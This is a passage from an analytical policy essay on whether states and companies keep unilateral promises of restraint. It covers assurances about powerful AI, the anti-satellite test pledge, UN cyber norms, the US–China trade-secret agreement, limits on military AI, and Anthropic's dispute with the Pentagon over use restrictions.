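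Who chooses to make a promise may matter more outside experiments. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard argued in 2011 that leaders seldom make threats as clear as those in experimental scenarios, because they want to be able to back down. They also argued that voters care more about whether a policy is good than whether it is consistent. If leaders make clear commitments mainly when they don't expect to want a way out, the clearest promises will be kept most often without constraining anyone very much.

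The president in Tomz's experiment also broke a promise to fight, whereas a declared limit is a promise to hold back. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, a paper on how the United States could reassure its rivals about powerful AI, Patell and Guest (2026) doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if the country seemed to gain from it. The surveys about Iran, in which Americans readily approved of a nuclear strike, partly support this doubt. But Patell and Guest also cite a 2025 survey experiment from which Takei concluded that audience costs can make assurances credible, so these costs are probably not zero.

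### Promises about powerful AI

Patell and Guest imagine that the United States develops AI so far ahead of other countries' that it could impose its will on them. They stress that this may never be possible. But a rival that feared it enough might start a war to prevent it, so the United States would want to promise not to use its AI to threaten the rival's survival. Could the rival believe that promise?

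One reason for doubt is what they call the power shift problem. In their model, an aggressive government gains V by breaking its promise and incurs a penalty m, so it keeps the promise only if m is at least as large as V. A penalty of 10 deters a breach worth 8, but it no longer does so if better AI raises the breach's value to 80. The penalty may also shrink, because countries punish a breach by refusing to trade or cooperate later, and a state with an overwhelming advantage might not need anyone's cooperation. The repeated game in the previous section assumed that the victim could retaliate in later rounds, but such a state would have no reason to fear retaliation.

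The type shift problem is that the government making the promise may not be the one that has to keep it. Elections and appointments bring in new people, and the same people may want different things once they have more power. Patell and Guest express this as a probability p that a restrained government becomes aggressive before it gets the advantage. If a preventive war would cost the rival c and being dominated would cost it B, the rival holds back only if

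p × B ≤ c.

If the rival would lose 10 from the war and 100 from domination, it can tolerate at most a 10% chance that the government changes. With several presidential elections between the promise and the technology, a cautious rival could easily put the chance above 10%, even if it trusted the president who made the promise.

Screening does not work here either. On von Stein's account, it worked for the IMF because a government that didn't intend to comply had too little to gain from signing. But a government that means to dominate its rivals gains more from being trusted than a peaceful one does, since trust buys it time to get the advantage. It would therefore make any up-front sacrifice that a peaceful government would make, and its rival would learn nothing from the sacrifice. A large enough penalty for breaking the promise does work in the model, but by binding governments instead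 of screening them. Both kinds of government make the promise and keep it, so the promise doesn't reveal which was willing.

Patell and Guest look for penalties that do not depend on public opinion. The United States could put assets in escrow with a third party, which would return them only if the United States kept its word. Because the United States might get the assets back and then attack, they suggest using assets it could leave in escrow indefinitely, such as AI chips in another country that Americans could keep using remotely. The host country could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its promise. But powerful AI could make the United States so rich that losing the chips would hardly matter, and a government able to overpower its rivals might also be able to take them back by force.

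Another proposal is to have important American assets lock or destroy themselves if the United States strikes first. Its proponents compare this to the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, under which UN sanctions would return automatically after a complaint unless the Security Council voted otherwise. A greater penalty makes a false alarm more dangerous, and an adversary would have a reason to cause one.

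Some of their proposals would make the promise impossible to break instead of punishing the breach. One is "active shields", weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. A rival would have to check that the restriction was real, that nobody could trigger the weapon by faking an attack, and that the United States did not also have plenty of ordinary weapons. Developers could also build AI that lacks the dangerous abilities or refuses to use them. But users often get around refusals, and even a system that reliably refused to attack could help with research that led to new weapons or to a successor without the restriction. The rival would also need to know that there was no secret AI system elsewhere, which might require intrusive monitoring of American data centres.

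Patell and Guest admit that the United States is very unlikely to accept devices like escrow today, and they aren't sure it should. For the near future they suggest milder steps, such as writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that specify how AI models should behave, appointing officials with a record of restraint and giving Congress more say over first strikes. Each step would be weak alone, but several together might be enough if rivals are unsure that a decisive advantage is possible or that the United States would abuse it. The promise would then only have to make a doubtful threat look somewhat less likely, and only until the rivals catch up.

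Their paper is about governments, but an AI company that promises to withhold a model faces milder versions of both problems. The profit from releasing the model may grow much faster than the embarrassment of breaking the promise, and the company may change its leaders or owners. Unlike a dominant state, it would have to answer to courts and customers.

### The pledge not to blow up satellites

In April 2022, Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would no longer carry out destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles, which are launched from the ground, a ship or an aircraft to hit a satellite. A Russian test the previous November had endangered the International Space Station and left more than a thousand pieces of hazardous debris, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *UK and South Korea Join Pledge Against Destructive ASAT Tests*.

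This pledge is a useful test of whether other countries copy a promise that a leading power makes alone. It was not an early limit, because four countries had already destroyed satellites in this way. Canada joined in May and New Zealand in July, and SpaceNews reported that Japan and Germany had brought the total to five by mid-September. Britain and South Korea followed in October. SpacePolicyOnline's *Three More Countries Join Pledge Against Destructive ASAT Tests* counted 13 after the Netherlands, Austria and Italy joined, and Stimson Center's *Shifting Out of Neutral* later counted 34 that had followed the United States.

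Of the first seven countries to make the pledge, only the United States had shown that it could destroy a satellite, as Data Center Dynamics' *UK and South Korea pledge not to conduct anti-satellite weapons tests* pointed out. None of the later joiners had shown this ability. The other three countries that had, China, India and Russia, stayed out. Some joiners may have given up a real option. Japan, for example, has ship-based interceptors of the same family that the United States used against a satellite in 2008. But for most joiners the pledge ruled out something they could not do, so their perfect compliance is almost purely a selection effect.

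In December 2022 the UN General Assembly voted 155 to 9, with 9 abstentions, for a resolution calling on all states to make the same commitment. China and Russia voted against it and India abstained. Far more governments were ready to recommend the pledge than to make it, although most would have given up nothing by doing so. Companies with satellites at risk and no missiles of their own supported it too. In November 2023, as *26 aerospace companies sign statement against destructive anti-satellite tests* reported, firms including the satellite operator Planet backed an end to such tests.

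The United States also gave up little by making the pledge. The Carnegie Endowment (2022) noted that the country depends heavily on satellites and so has an unusually large interest in avoiding debris. It also noted that since the Cold War the United States had never stated an intention to field a dedicated weapon of this type. The pledge covers only tests that create debris and leaves the country free to develop such a weapon. It also brought a diplomatic benefit. According to the Stimson Center, the United States had often been on the defensive at the UN because it opposed a Russian and Chinese draft treaty on space weapons without offering an alternative. The pledge shifted the discussion from which objects count as weapons to which behaviour is responsible.

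A few years without a test by China, India or Russia would be weak evidence that the pledge restrained them. The three countries carried out only three destructive tests between January 2007 and November 2021, or about one every five years. If tests came at random at that rate, there would be a 67% chance of seeing none in any two-year period, even without a pledge. For a 15-year period, the chance would be about 5%. Records from inside one of the three governments could settle the question much sooner if they showed that officials had wanted a test and lost the argument because of the pledge.

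## States' rules for cyber operations, 2013 to 2026

Promises about cyber operations are harder to check than the pledge on satellite tests. Anyone with a good radar can count the debris from a destroyed satellite, but a company may take months to notice that hackers have copied its files, and longer to learn who sent the hackers. States also made these promises after cyber operations were already in use. By 2010, many governments were spying through computer networks, and malicious code that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel had wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant.

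### The eleven norms of 2015

Russia proposed a binding UN agreement on cybersecurity in 1998. According to RUSI's *UN Norms*, a 2026 commentary that the American analyst James Lewis wrote for a British defence think tank, Russia wanted to constrain the United States in a military technology where Russia was far behind. Other governments did not accept a treaty, so Russia suggested a small group of government experts instead. The first group failed because of American opposition. In 2013, the third agreed that international law, and the UN Charter in particular, applies to cyberspace. The fourth had members from twenty countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Britain, and in 2015 it agreed on eleven voluntary norms. In substance, they ask states to:

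1. cooperate to make the use of computer networks more stable and secure;
2. consider all the relevant information about an incident, including how hard it is to identify the attacker;
3. not knowingly let anyone use their territory for internationally wrongful acts in cyberspace;
4. help one another prosecute criminals and terrorists who use computer networks;
5. respect human rights online, including privacy;
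6. not carry out or knowingly support unlawful operations that intentionally damage critical infrastructure or impair its service to the public;
7. protect their own critical infrastructure;
8. respond when another state asks for help with an attack on its critical infrastructure;
9. take reasonable steps to secure supply chains and prevent the spread of malicious tools and hidden functions;
10. encourage people to report software flaws responsibly, and share remedies;
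11. not harm another state's computer emergency response teams, or use their own to attack others.

Every UN member has since endorsed these norms. Mraz (2026), in *Securing Cyberspace for Peace*, calls them political commitments rather than legally binding obligations.

Most of the list is about protection and mutual help. Only the rules on critical infrastructure and emergency response teams directly restrict what a government's hackers may attack. The infrastructure rule covers only operations that a state conducts "contrary to its obligations under international law", so a government that thinks its attack is lawful can say the rule does not apply. The rule also includes nothing about preparing for an attack. In February 2024, American agencies reported that Chinese state hackers had kept access to some US infrastructure networks for at least five years, apparently to be able to cause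 disruption in a crisis. China denied this. Even if the report is right, one could argue that the hackers had not broken the rule, because they had not yet switched anything off.

An early test of the norm on infrastructure came in December 2015, when hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. American prosecutors did not charge Russian military intelligence officers over the attack until 2020. If the charges are correct, Russia attacked a power grid within months of agreeing to the norm.

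The experts left out espionage and any general ban on attacks. Lewis explains in his RUSI commentary that UN negotiators routinely exclude spying because it is too sensitive. Russia and China objected to naming the laws of armed conflict, saying that this would legitimise conflict in cyberspace. The 2015 report does mention humanity, necessity, proportionality and distinction, but does not say that these principles come from those laws. Some Western governments were content with the impasse because it left them freer to act. The experts in effect assumed that states would keep attacking one another's networks and tried to protect a few targets, as Roosevelt had tried to do with bombing in 1939.

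### A permanent forum without a ban

The next group of experts failed to agree on a report in 2017. The General Assembly then created a working group open to all UN members, which met from 2019 to 2021, and a second one, which finished in July 2025. The second group's final report reaffirmed the eleven norms and added little to them. Delegates had proposed two more, on access to information technology and on countermeasures, but the group adopted neither. The 2015 norms remain the most that states have agreed to at the UN, and they do not address AI.

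The report's main practical result was the Global Mechanism, a permanent UN body that holds annual plenary meetings. One of its two subgroups deals with threats, norms, international law and confidence-building measures, and the other helps countries that lack expertise. Like its predecessors, the Global Mechanism decides by consensus, so a single state can block a new norm.

Lewis doubts that a broader limit is possible now, because "no major power is willing to renounce offensive cyber operations". The Cuban Missile Crisis frightened the superpowers into decades of arms negotiations, and no cyberattack has caused comparable fear. The usual arms control measures are also poorly suited to cyber operations. Armies can announce an exercise in advance or accept a ceiling on tanks, but hackers who announce an operation lose their access to the target. Lewis considers outside inspection technically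 difficult and politically unacceptable. He estimates that perhaps fifty countries have offensive capabilities, so most governments in the negotiations could not mount a serious attack, and the few that could are unwilling to discuss it in front of the rest.

This is a strong argument against expecting a general ban, but it leaves room for a narrower one. States banned blinding lasers while keeping lasers for other purposes, and Lewis himself suggests that they could promise not to plant disruptive code in each other's infrastructure in peacetime. He concedes that this would inconvenience attackers. It would hamper them much more than the laser ban hampered armies, since a hacker who has to break in after a war begins may be too late.

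Even a norm that states often break can be useful to those who accuse them. In *A New Old Threat*, a brief from the Trump administration's first term, Segal and Laskai urged the United States to bring in allies when it accused China of stealing trade secrets. The dispute would then look like Chinese defiance of a widely accepted norm rather than a private quarrel with Washington. Their model was the response to Russian hacking. In February 2018, seven countries blamed Russia for NotPetya, malware that had spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. Eight months later, five governments accused Russian military intelligence of further operations, including hacking the World Anti-Doping Agency.

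Joint accusations show that governments can coordinate, but not that the norms led them to do so. The United States and six close partners blamed Russia for NotPetya, but they might have shared intelligence and agreed on a statement without any UN text. A country citing the norms against a friend would be stronger evidence that the norms matter. Accusations also seem to have done little to stop the attacks. Lewis writes that violations of sovereignty in cyberspace are routine and that governments have grown used to them, though he still expects norms to have a stabilising effect in the long term.

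### The promise not to steal trade secrets

Two months after the 2015 report, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping made a narrower promise, and outsiders could partly measure whether they kept it. Neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", including trade secrets, "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". The White House's *FACT SHEET* (2015) also announced a hotline and a twice-yearly ministerial dialogue where each side could complain about slow or poor responses to its requests for help.

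Spying for national security remained acceptable to both governments. The United States gave up little, because it had already decided not to conduct commercial espionage as it defined the term, according to The Diplomat's *Evaluating the US-China Cybersecurity Agreement, Part 1* (2017). China had not previously accepted the American distinction between spying for the state and spying for companies. Any evidence that the promise changed behaviour therefore has to come from China's conduct.

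The best public count of break-ins by suspected Chinese groups is in *Redline Drawn* (2016), by the American security company FireEye. FireEye tracked 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for Chinese state interests, and identified 262 successful break-ins from early 2013 to mid-2016, 182 of them at American organisations. FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) gives monthly figures from the same research, which fell from more than 70 intrusions in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016.

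FireEye could see only part of the activity, mostly through its own customers. Its monthly chart counts the break-ins active in each month, so one that lasted six months presumably appears six times. Some of the drop could therefore have come from victims removing intruders sooner. But FireEye had no commercial reason to exaggerate the decline. MIT Technology Review reported that when the company announced layoffs of about a tenth of its staff that August, executives blamed the fall in Chinese hacking. The heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the CIA also said they were seeing less of it.

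FireEye found that the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before Obama and Xi met. Activity dropped again in the run-up to Xi's visit, possibly because China wanted to avoid embarrassment. The promise could therefore have caused at most the part of the decline that came after it, or shortly before it in anticipation.

American pressure fits the dates better. In May 2014, the Justice Department charged five Chinese army officers with stealing trade secrets from American companies, the first such charges against a foreign government's personnel. The decline began within weeks or months. The threat of sanctions came too late to have started it, since Obama authorised them only in April 2015 and newspapers first reported specific plans that summer. But the threat probably explains why China made the promise. Segal and Laskai say sanctions would have overshadowed Xi's visit, so Beijing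 sent Meng Jianzhu, one of the Communist Party's highest officials, to negotiate.

FireEye also pointed to changes inside China, where Xi was bringing military hacking under central control and cracking down on officers who used state resources for their own ends. One FireEye manager suggested that merging the army's cyber units had caused an "administrative lull". But China did not create the Strategic Support Force, which took over those units, until 31 December 2015, about eighteen months after the decline began. The crackdown on private use of state resources was under way by early 2013, so it is a more plausible cause of the initial decline. The reorganisation could have kept the numbers low later.

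FireEye's chief intelligence strategist, Daniel McWhorter, told MIT Technology Review that the agreement was feasible because China had already changed direction. Von Stein found the same kind of selection effect in currency promises, where governments usually removed restrictions before promising not to impose them. Xi's promise could still have had force, because once he had made it in public, a Chinese official who wanted to resume commercial hacking would have had to risk embarrassing him.

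Hacking also continued on a smaller scale. Between September 2015 and June 2016, FireEye saw 13 of the groups break into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan. One group collected data on an American technology company's navigation software, apparently preparing to copy it. Navigation software can guide missiles as well as commercial products, so even a detailed record of the break-in would not prove that it violated the agreement.

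FireEye's figures may overstate the change in China's conduct, because some hackers may have turned to other countries or become harder to catch. The Council on Foreign Relations cited a finding by Kaspersky, a Russian security company, that Chinese hacking of Russia's defence, nuclear and aviation industries rose nearly threefold in the first seven months of 2016.

### When did the promise fail?

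In November 2018, Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, said that China was "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement. He also said that attacks had dropped dramatically since 2015, according to the South China Morning Post. Bloomberg reported that he thought China's behaviour had worsened over the previous year. Segal and Laskai describe a three-year break in commercial hacking, whereas Lewis says the agreement collapsed after a few months. The Strategist's *Careful what you wish for* argues that evidence of any intrusion since 2015 that blatantly breaks the agreement's exact terms is limited.

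They disagree partly because the promise depends on intent, which investigators can rarely see. By Lewis's account, both governments accepted spying on companies for national security, but China thought this included stealing commercial technology to build up its industry. He adds that China was unable or reluctant to control private thieves. A government that did not "knowingly support" such thieves could claim to have kept its word. This vagueness helped the two presidents reach an agreement, but it also made it harder to hold China to it afterwards.

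Segal and Laskai offer two explanations for the return of commercial hacking. China may never have meant to stop, and may have used the promise to get diplomatic credit for moving espionage from noisy army units to more skilled hackers in the Ministry of State Security. Or it may have lost its reason to cooperate when the Trump administration restricted Chinese investment and imposed tariffs. If Joyce was right about the timing, the hacking revived in late 2017 or soon after, before the main tariffs of 2018, although relations were already worsening. The change of agency explains both the lull and the return, so it seems the more likely main cause. But Chinese leaders could have planned that change and still waited to see what they would gain from the promise.

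The wording of the promise outlasted the restraint. The United States had not put its norm against commercial espionage to the UN experts in 2015, probably because it expected China and Russia to block it, according to The Diplomat. Within about two months of the Obama–Xi agreement, China had made a similar deal with Britain, and G20 leaders had accepted the norm. China also made promises to Australia and Canada. The Carnegie Endowment argued in 2021 that the US–China agreement had made this wider adoption much easier. In Finnemore and Sikkink's terms, China was a critical state, because a norm against commercial hacking could achieve little without China's support.

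Other governments could then cite China's promises when accusing it of hacking. In December 2018, Britain accused hackers working for the Ministry of State Security of a worldwide campaign to steal trade secrets, and said the campaign broke promises China had made to Britain in 2015 and to the G20. Before those promises, Britain could have complained only of theft. The accusation did not stop Chinese hacking, so the gain was mostly diplomatic.

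### What companies promised in 2018

Governments conduct many of their cyber operations through products that private companies make and run. In April 2018, 34 technology companies led by Microsoft signed the Cybersecurity Tech Accord and promised to protect customers everywhere and not to help governments launch cyberattacks on innocent citizens and enterprises. Facebook, Cisco, Oracle, Nokia, SAP and FireEye signed. Amazon, Apple and Google did not, nor did any company from Russia, China, Iran or North Korea. The number of signatories later passed 150.

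The accord does not define "innocent", so a signatory could still help its government attack a hostile army or a criminal gang. It also has no inspectors or penalties. Many signatories had a commercial reason to join, because Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance in 2013 had made foreign customers suspicious of American technology. A company that no government had ever asked for help with an attack gave up nothing by signing.

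Apple stayed out of the accord, but in 2016 it had refused to write software for unlocking a dead gunman's iPhone and fought the FBI in court, so not signing did not mean that a company was eager to help governments. A refusal like Apple's is much better evidence of a company's limits than a signature, but it became public only because the FBI went to court. When governments want help with secret operations, they ask in secret and may forbid the company to mention the request, so outsiders have almost no way to tell whether the accord has ever changed a company's answer.

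### Britain talks about its attacks

On 20 November 2026, Newsweek's *The secret cyber attack war is coming into the open* (Matthews, 2026) reported that General Sir Rob Magowan, head of Britain's Cyber and Specialist Operations Command, had confirmed offensive cyber operations against Russia, China, Iran and North Korea. Speaking to Sky News, he replied "Absolutely" when asked whether Britain's National Cyber Force was conducting offensive operations. He said the four countries were threats that were carrying out their own operations, and that they had to understand there would be consequences. He did not identify any particular operation.

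Britain had already disclosed some of its offensive cyber activity before the statement that Anews' *UK confirms offensive cyber operations targeting Russia, China, Iran, North Korea* (2026) called the first public confirmation by a senior commander. Forces News reported that an earlier commander, General Sir Patrick Sanders, had described attacks on an enemy's servers in support of Iraqi forces and listed the same four countries as the most dangerous in cyberspace. In April 2023, GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, disclosed that the National Cyber Force operated daily. Dearden's *UK spies waging cyber attacks to ‘weaken adversaries’ including Russia and Iran* (2023) described attacks on hostile states. The force also published its first public doctrine paper in 2023, according to Martin's *UK appoints new commander of National Cyber Force* (2026).

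Talking openly about cyber attacks could weaken restraint by making them seem ordinary. Jason Healey, a former White House director of cyber policy, told Newsweek that cyber operations had become a normal part of military work, and that commanders talk about them to get bigger budgets. He rejected the idea that openness intimidates adversaries. He thought the sabotage of Iran's enrichment programme and Snowden's disclosures had left few doubts about American abilities, but other states responded by trying to catch up. If Healey is right, Britain's rivals may treat Magowan's interview as one more reason to build up their cyber forces. But they already had such forces, so the interview probably has more effect on countries still deciding whether to create them.

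Openness can also help define how responsible attackers behave. Another RUSI commentary warns that China and Russia may shape the rules of cyberspace unless Western states counter them, and recommends that Britain talk publicly about responsible offensive practice. Britain's 2023 paper said its operations should be accountable, precise and calibrated. Publishing such standards gives critics something to hold a government to, but they cannot check whether Britain's operations meet its standards while nearly all the details remain secret.

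Magowan's statement did not contradict the 2015 norms, because Britain never promised to give up offensive operations. The norms are more relevant to an attack in France a few weeks earlier. On the night of 11 October 2026, hackers manipulated the defrosting controls of refrigerators at more than 700 retail sites, destroying food and starting fires in at least 15 places. French authorities blamed a unit linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and Iran denied it. The denial suggests that sabotaging civilian services is still harder to defend in public than hacking an adversary, though it may only reflect fear of retaliation. A government would do more damage to the norms if it admitted to an attack like this one and argued that it had a right to carry it out.

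## States' limits on military AI, 2012 to 2026

Governments started setting limits on autonomous weapons at an earlier stage than on cyber operations, where many were already hacking one another when they agreed on norms. On 21 November 2012 the US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, usually described as the first national policy on autonomous weapons. A few weapons could already pick their own targets, such as ship guns that shoot down incoming missiles and drones that home in on radars, but there was no public evidence of an army sending out machines to look for people to kill.

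### What the American directive requires

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. The person who launches it may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026).

The directive's central rule is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate". American diplomats told the UN in 2018 that the right level depends on the weapon and the situation, and that human judgment does not require manual control. On this view, a commander who sends drones into a valley to destroy any tank they find has exercised judgment, even though nobody approves the individual strikes.

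The directive therefore sets conditions on weapons without banning any. It requires realistic testing, a legal review and the approval of senior officials, once before development and again before troops receive the weapon. Some weapons are exempt from the senior review, including supervised systems that defend crewed bases and ships against incoming missiles, and the deputy defence secretary can waive it when there is an urgent military need. A revision in January 2023 kept the rule on human judgment and extended the exemption to systems that protect uncrewed vehicles. The Pentagon can change these conditions on its own.

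### Where the wording went

In 2013 a UN special rapporteur called for a moratorium on robotic weapons. According to *Architecture Without an Architect* (Chesterman, 2026), an essay on the global governance of AI, this helped put the weapons on the UN's agenda. The same year, the British group Article 36 proposed keeping weapons under "meaningful human control". Campaigners still prefer this phrase, but the United States has resisted it. "Control" suggests that someone can steer or stop a weapon while it operates, whereas a commander can exercise judgment entirely before launch.

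UN talks began in Geneva in 2014 under the convention on inhumane weapons, which also contains the ban on blinding lasers. By 2024, CIGI observed, they had produced little except eleven guiding principles from 2019. Under the principles, people remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, but the text includes neither the American phrase nor the campaigners'. A 2025 working draft combined the two in its call for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". American wording had therefore spread to the UN talks, including its most elastic word, "appropriate".

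In February 2023 the United States published a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The first version called for "appropriate levels of human judgment" and for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The version that other governments endorsed that November omitted both passages and called only for "appropriate care". Nearly sixty governments had endorsed it by late 2024, but not China or Russia. Most of the endorsing governments have no nuclear weapons, which may be why the United States dropped the nuclear clause. That doesn't explain why it also dropped the reference to human judgment, though a vaguer text is easier to sign. CIGI notes that critics mainly faulted the declaration for not defining "responsible AI".

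In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, much as the United States, Britain and France had in 2022. Neither Biden nor Xi had any obvious wish to give that decision to a machine, so they probably gave up little by agreeing. The statement included no way to check compliance, but it recorded agreement between two rivals who agreed on little else about military AI.

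A year later, the UN General Assembly tried to extend the promise by demanding human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, 118 states voted in favour, 9 voted against and 44 abstained. Six of the nine opponents have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. China did not vote against it. The resolution covers much more than the final decision to use nuclear weapons, since these systems also carry warnings and messages, and armies may want AI to help with both. The American, British and French votes therefore show that three states that had made the promise early were unwilling to extend it, not that they had retreated from it.

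### The summits

The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on responsible military AI, known as REAIM. At The Hague in February 2023, about 60 governments, including the United States and China, endorsed a short call to action. In Seoul in September 2024, about 60 of the roughly 90 governments present endorsed a longer "blueprint", but China did not. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 governments present endorsed the resulting document, and the United States and China were not among them.

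A norm that was about to spread rapidly should have been gaining supporters, especially the states whose support mattered most. But the Spanish text was more concrete than its predecessors, so some governments may have objected to the details rather than the principle. The United States had also changed presidents since the Seoul summit. In A Coruña, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described the problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which governments want responsible limits but fear restricting themselves while their adversaries do not.

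### Geneva, November 2026

In October 2026, 163 states voted in the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, for negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026) lists five votes against: the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea. The United States had voted for the Assembly's first resolution on these weapons in 2023, so the large majority had lost its most important member as its demands kept getting stronger.

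The parties to the inhumane weapons convention met in Geneva the following month. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument, and about a hundred countries supported binding rules, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. But the parties decide by consensus, and the United States, Russia and Israel objected. The Ukrainian news site LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), citing The Guardian, reported that Russia had dragged out the proceedings.

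After overnight talks, delegates reached a compromise on 21 November. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported that a group of government experts has two years to draft an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding text remained open. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026) quotes the campaign Stop Killer Robots describing a "watered-down mandate".

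### What armies did meanwhile

In 2021, UN investigators reported that forces in Libya had used Turkish-made drones programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. They did not establish that the drones had killed anyone that way. The war in Ukraine has given armies a much stronger reason to want autonomy. Both sides jam the radio signals that guide drones, and a drone that can finish an attack alone keeps working after it loses contact with its pilot. In many such drones, a person still chooses the target and the software only follows it, so they don't meet the American definition of an autonomous weapon. But an engineer who has built a drone that recognises and tracks a tank has already built much of what the drone would need to choose the tank itself.

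It is hard to establish how often armies have let weapons strike independently. Activists cited by Africanews say drones with this ability have been used in combat in a few places but are not yet widespread. Anews cautions that public information often does not reveal how much a person was involved in a particular attack. The same weapon may be able to strike with or without human control, and its wreckage will not necessarily show which mode the operator selected.

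Governments that favour limits have mostly not objected to Ukraine's military use of AI. Chesterman writes that many quietly tolerated its use of lethal autonomous weapons because they sympathised with its defence against Russia. Some have helped Ukraine, including Germany, which has paid for Ukrainian drones with AI guidance though it has long supported banning weapons that operate entirely outside human control. The funding need not contradict that position if a person picks the target, but it gives Germany little reason to scrutinise how the drones are used.

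Ukraine was among the countries that backed or could accept a protocol in Geneva, according to LB.ua. Taking that position may have carried little risk, even for a country fighting for its survival, because Russia was always likely to block consensus and a protocol could have allowed the drones that Ukraine relies on.

Kempkey and colleagues argue that smaller wars also let armies test AI weapons, and that the battlefield results then spur competition between great powers. They suspect that time pressure and scarcity during a war push armies to deploy systems sooner. Tolerance of Ukraine's drones could therefore weaken the norm beyond Ukraine, because other armies will learn which systems work and may cite the absence of criticism when they use those systems for worse causes.

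### Preparing a treaty or replacing one

Supporters of non-binding declarations think they prepare the way for binding rules. CIGI recommends adding more technical and operational detail now and building towards an institutional regime that covers weapons from production to use. The Geneva talks offer some evidence for the supporters' view. Before the review conference, the expert group had agreed on elements of an instrument while leaving its legal status open. States that disagree about law have therefore already agreed on some of the substance, which governments can start from if they later want a treaty.

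Critics suspect that the declarations legitimise the weapons and take the place of a ban. Governments that promise to use military AI responsibly take for granted that armies will use it, and those that oppose a treaty can offer the promise as a respectable alternative. CIGI reports a related worry that new norms could divert attention and resources from the humanitarian law that already applies.

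The voting record counts against the strongest version of this criticism. Nearly sixty governments endorsed the American declaration, but only five countries voted against negotiations in October 2026, so endorsing it evidently did not turn most signatories against a treaty. Under a consensus rule, however, the opponents must also be persuaded, and a declaration can displace a treaty by giving just one powerful government a way to refuse it. The United States might have refused anyway, as Russia did without ever endorsing the declaration, so the declaration probably had little effect.

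Neither group can yet point to much change in conduct. No one has publicly shown that an army gave up an autonomous weapon because of the directive, the declaration or a summit, and the reviews that might have stopped such a weapon take place inside the Pentagon.

### Anthropic's two conditions

A supplier can also try to limit what a military does with AI. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The Pentagon's contract terms were looser than ordinary customers' and permitted offensive cyber operations, but they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, which sets out the undisputed facts of the later quarrel, describes these limits as purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical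 means of enforcing them and could not see directly how the Pentagon used Claude.

Anthropic's restrictions initially drew no objections. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon asked it to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two.

Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. He did not claim that autonomous weapons were wrong in themselves, and he allowed that they might one day prove critical to national defence. In his public statement of 26 February 2026, he referred to what "today's technology can safely and reliably do". Better models could therefore remove the limit on weapons. He also repeatedly offered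 to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The Pentagon held that the government decides how to fight within the law and that no vendor can veto its decisions. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to WFMD, a Maryland radio station. If so, the Pentagon wanted the right to do things it did not plan to do. But "human involvement" could mean only a commander's decision to launch, so his denial did not rule out weapons that Anthropic's terms would have excluded.

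On 24 February, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the government and its partners, or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to comply. Judge Rita Lin later pointed out that the first threat treated the company as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential to national security.

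Amodei refused. Shortly before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, including non-military work. In early March the Pentagon formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws. The Pentagon had normally reserved this label for firms tied to foreign adversaries, according to Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a repost of remarks on CNBC.

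### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in California and Washington on 9 March. On 26 March the US District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) temporarily blocked the government from enforcing Trump's order. On 8 April the appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the designation challenged there. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial management of military AI during a war, according to Clearinghouse's case history, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

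In August, Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. She struck down one of the two designations, and wrote that the Pentagon could choose any supplier but could not punish Anthropic for its opinions. The Next Web's *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation* reported that the government would appeal.

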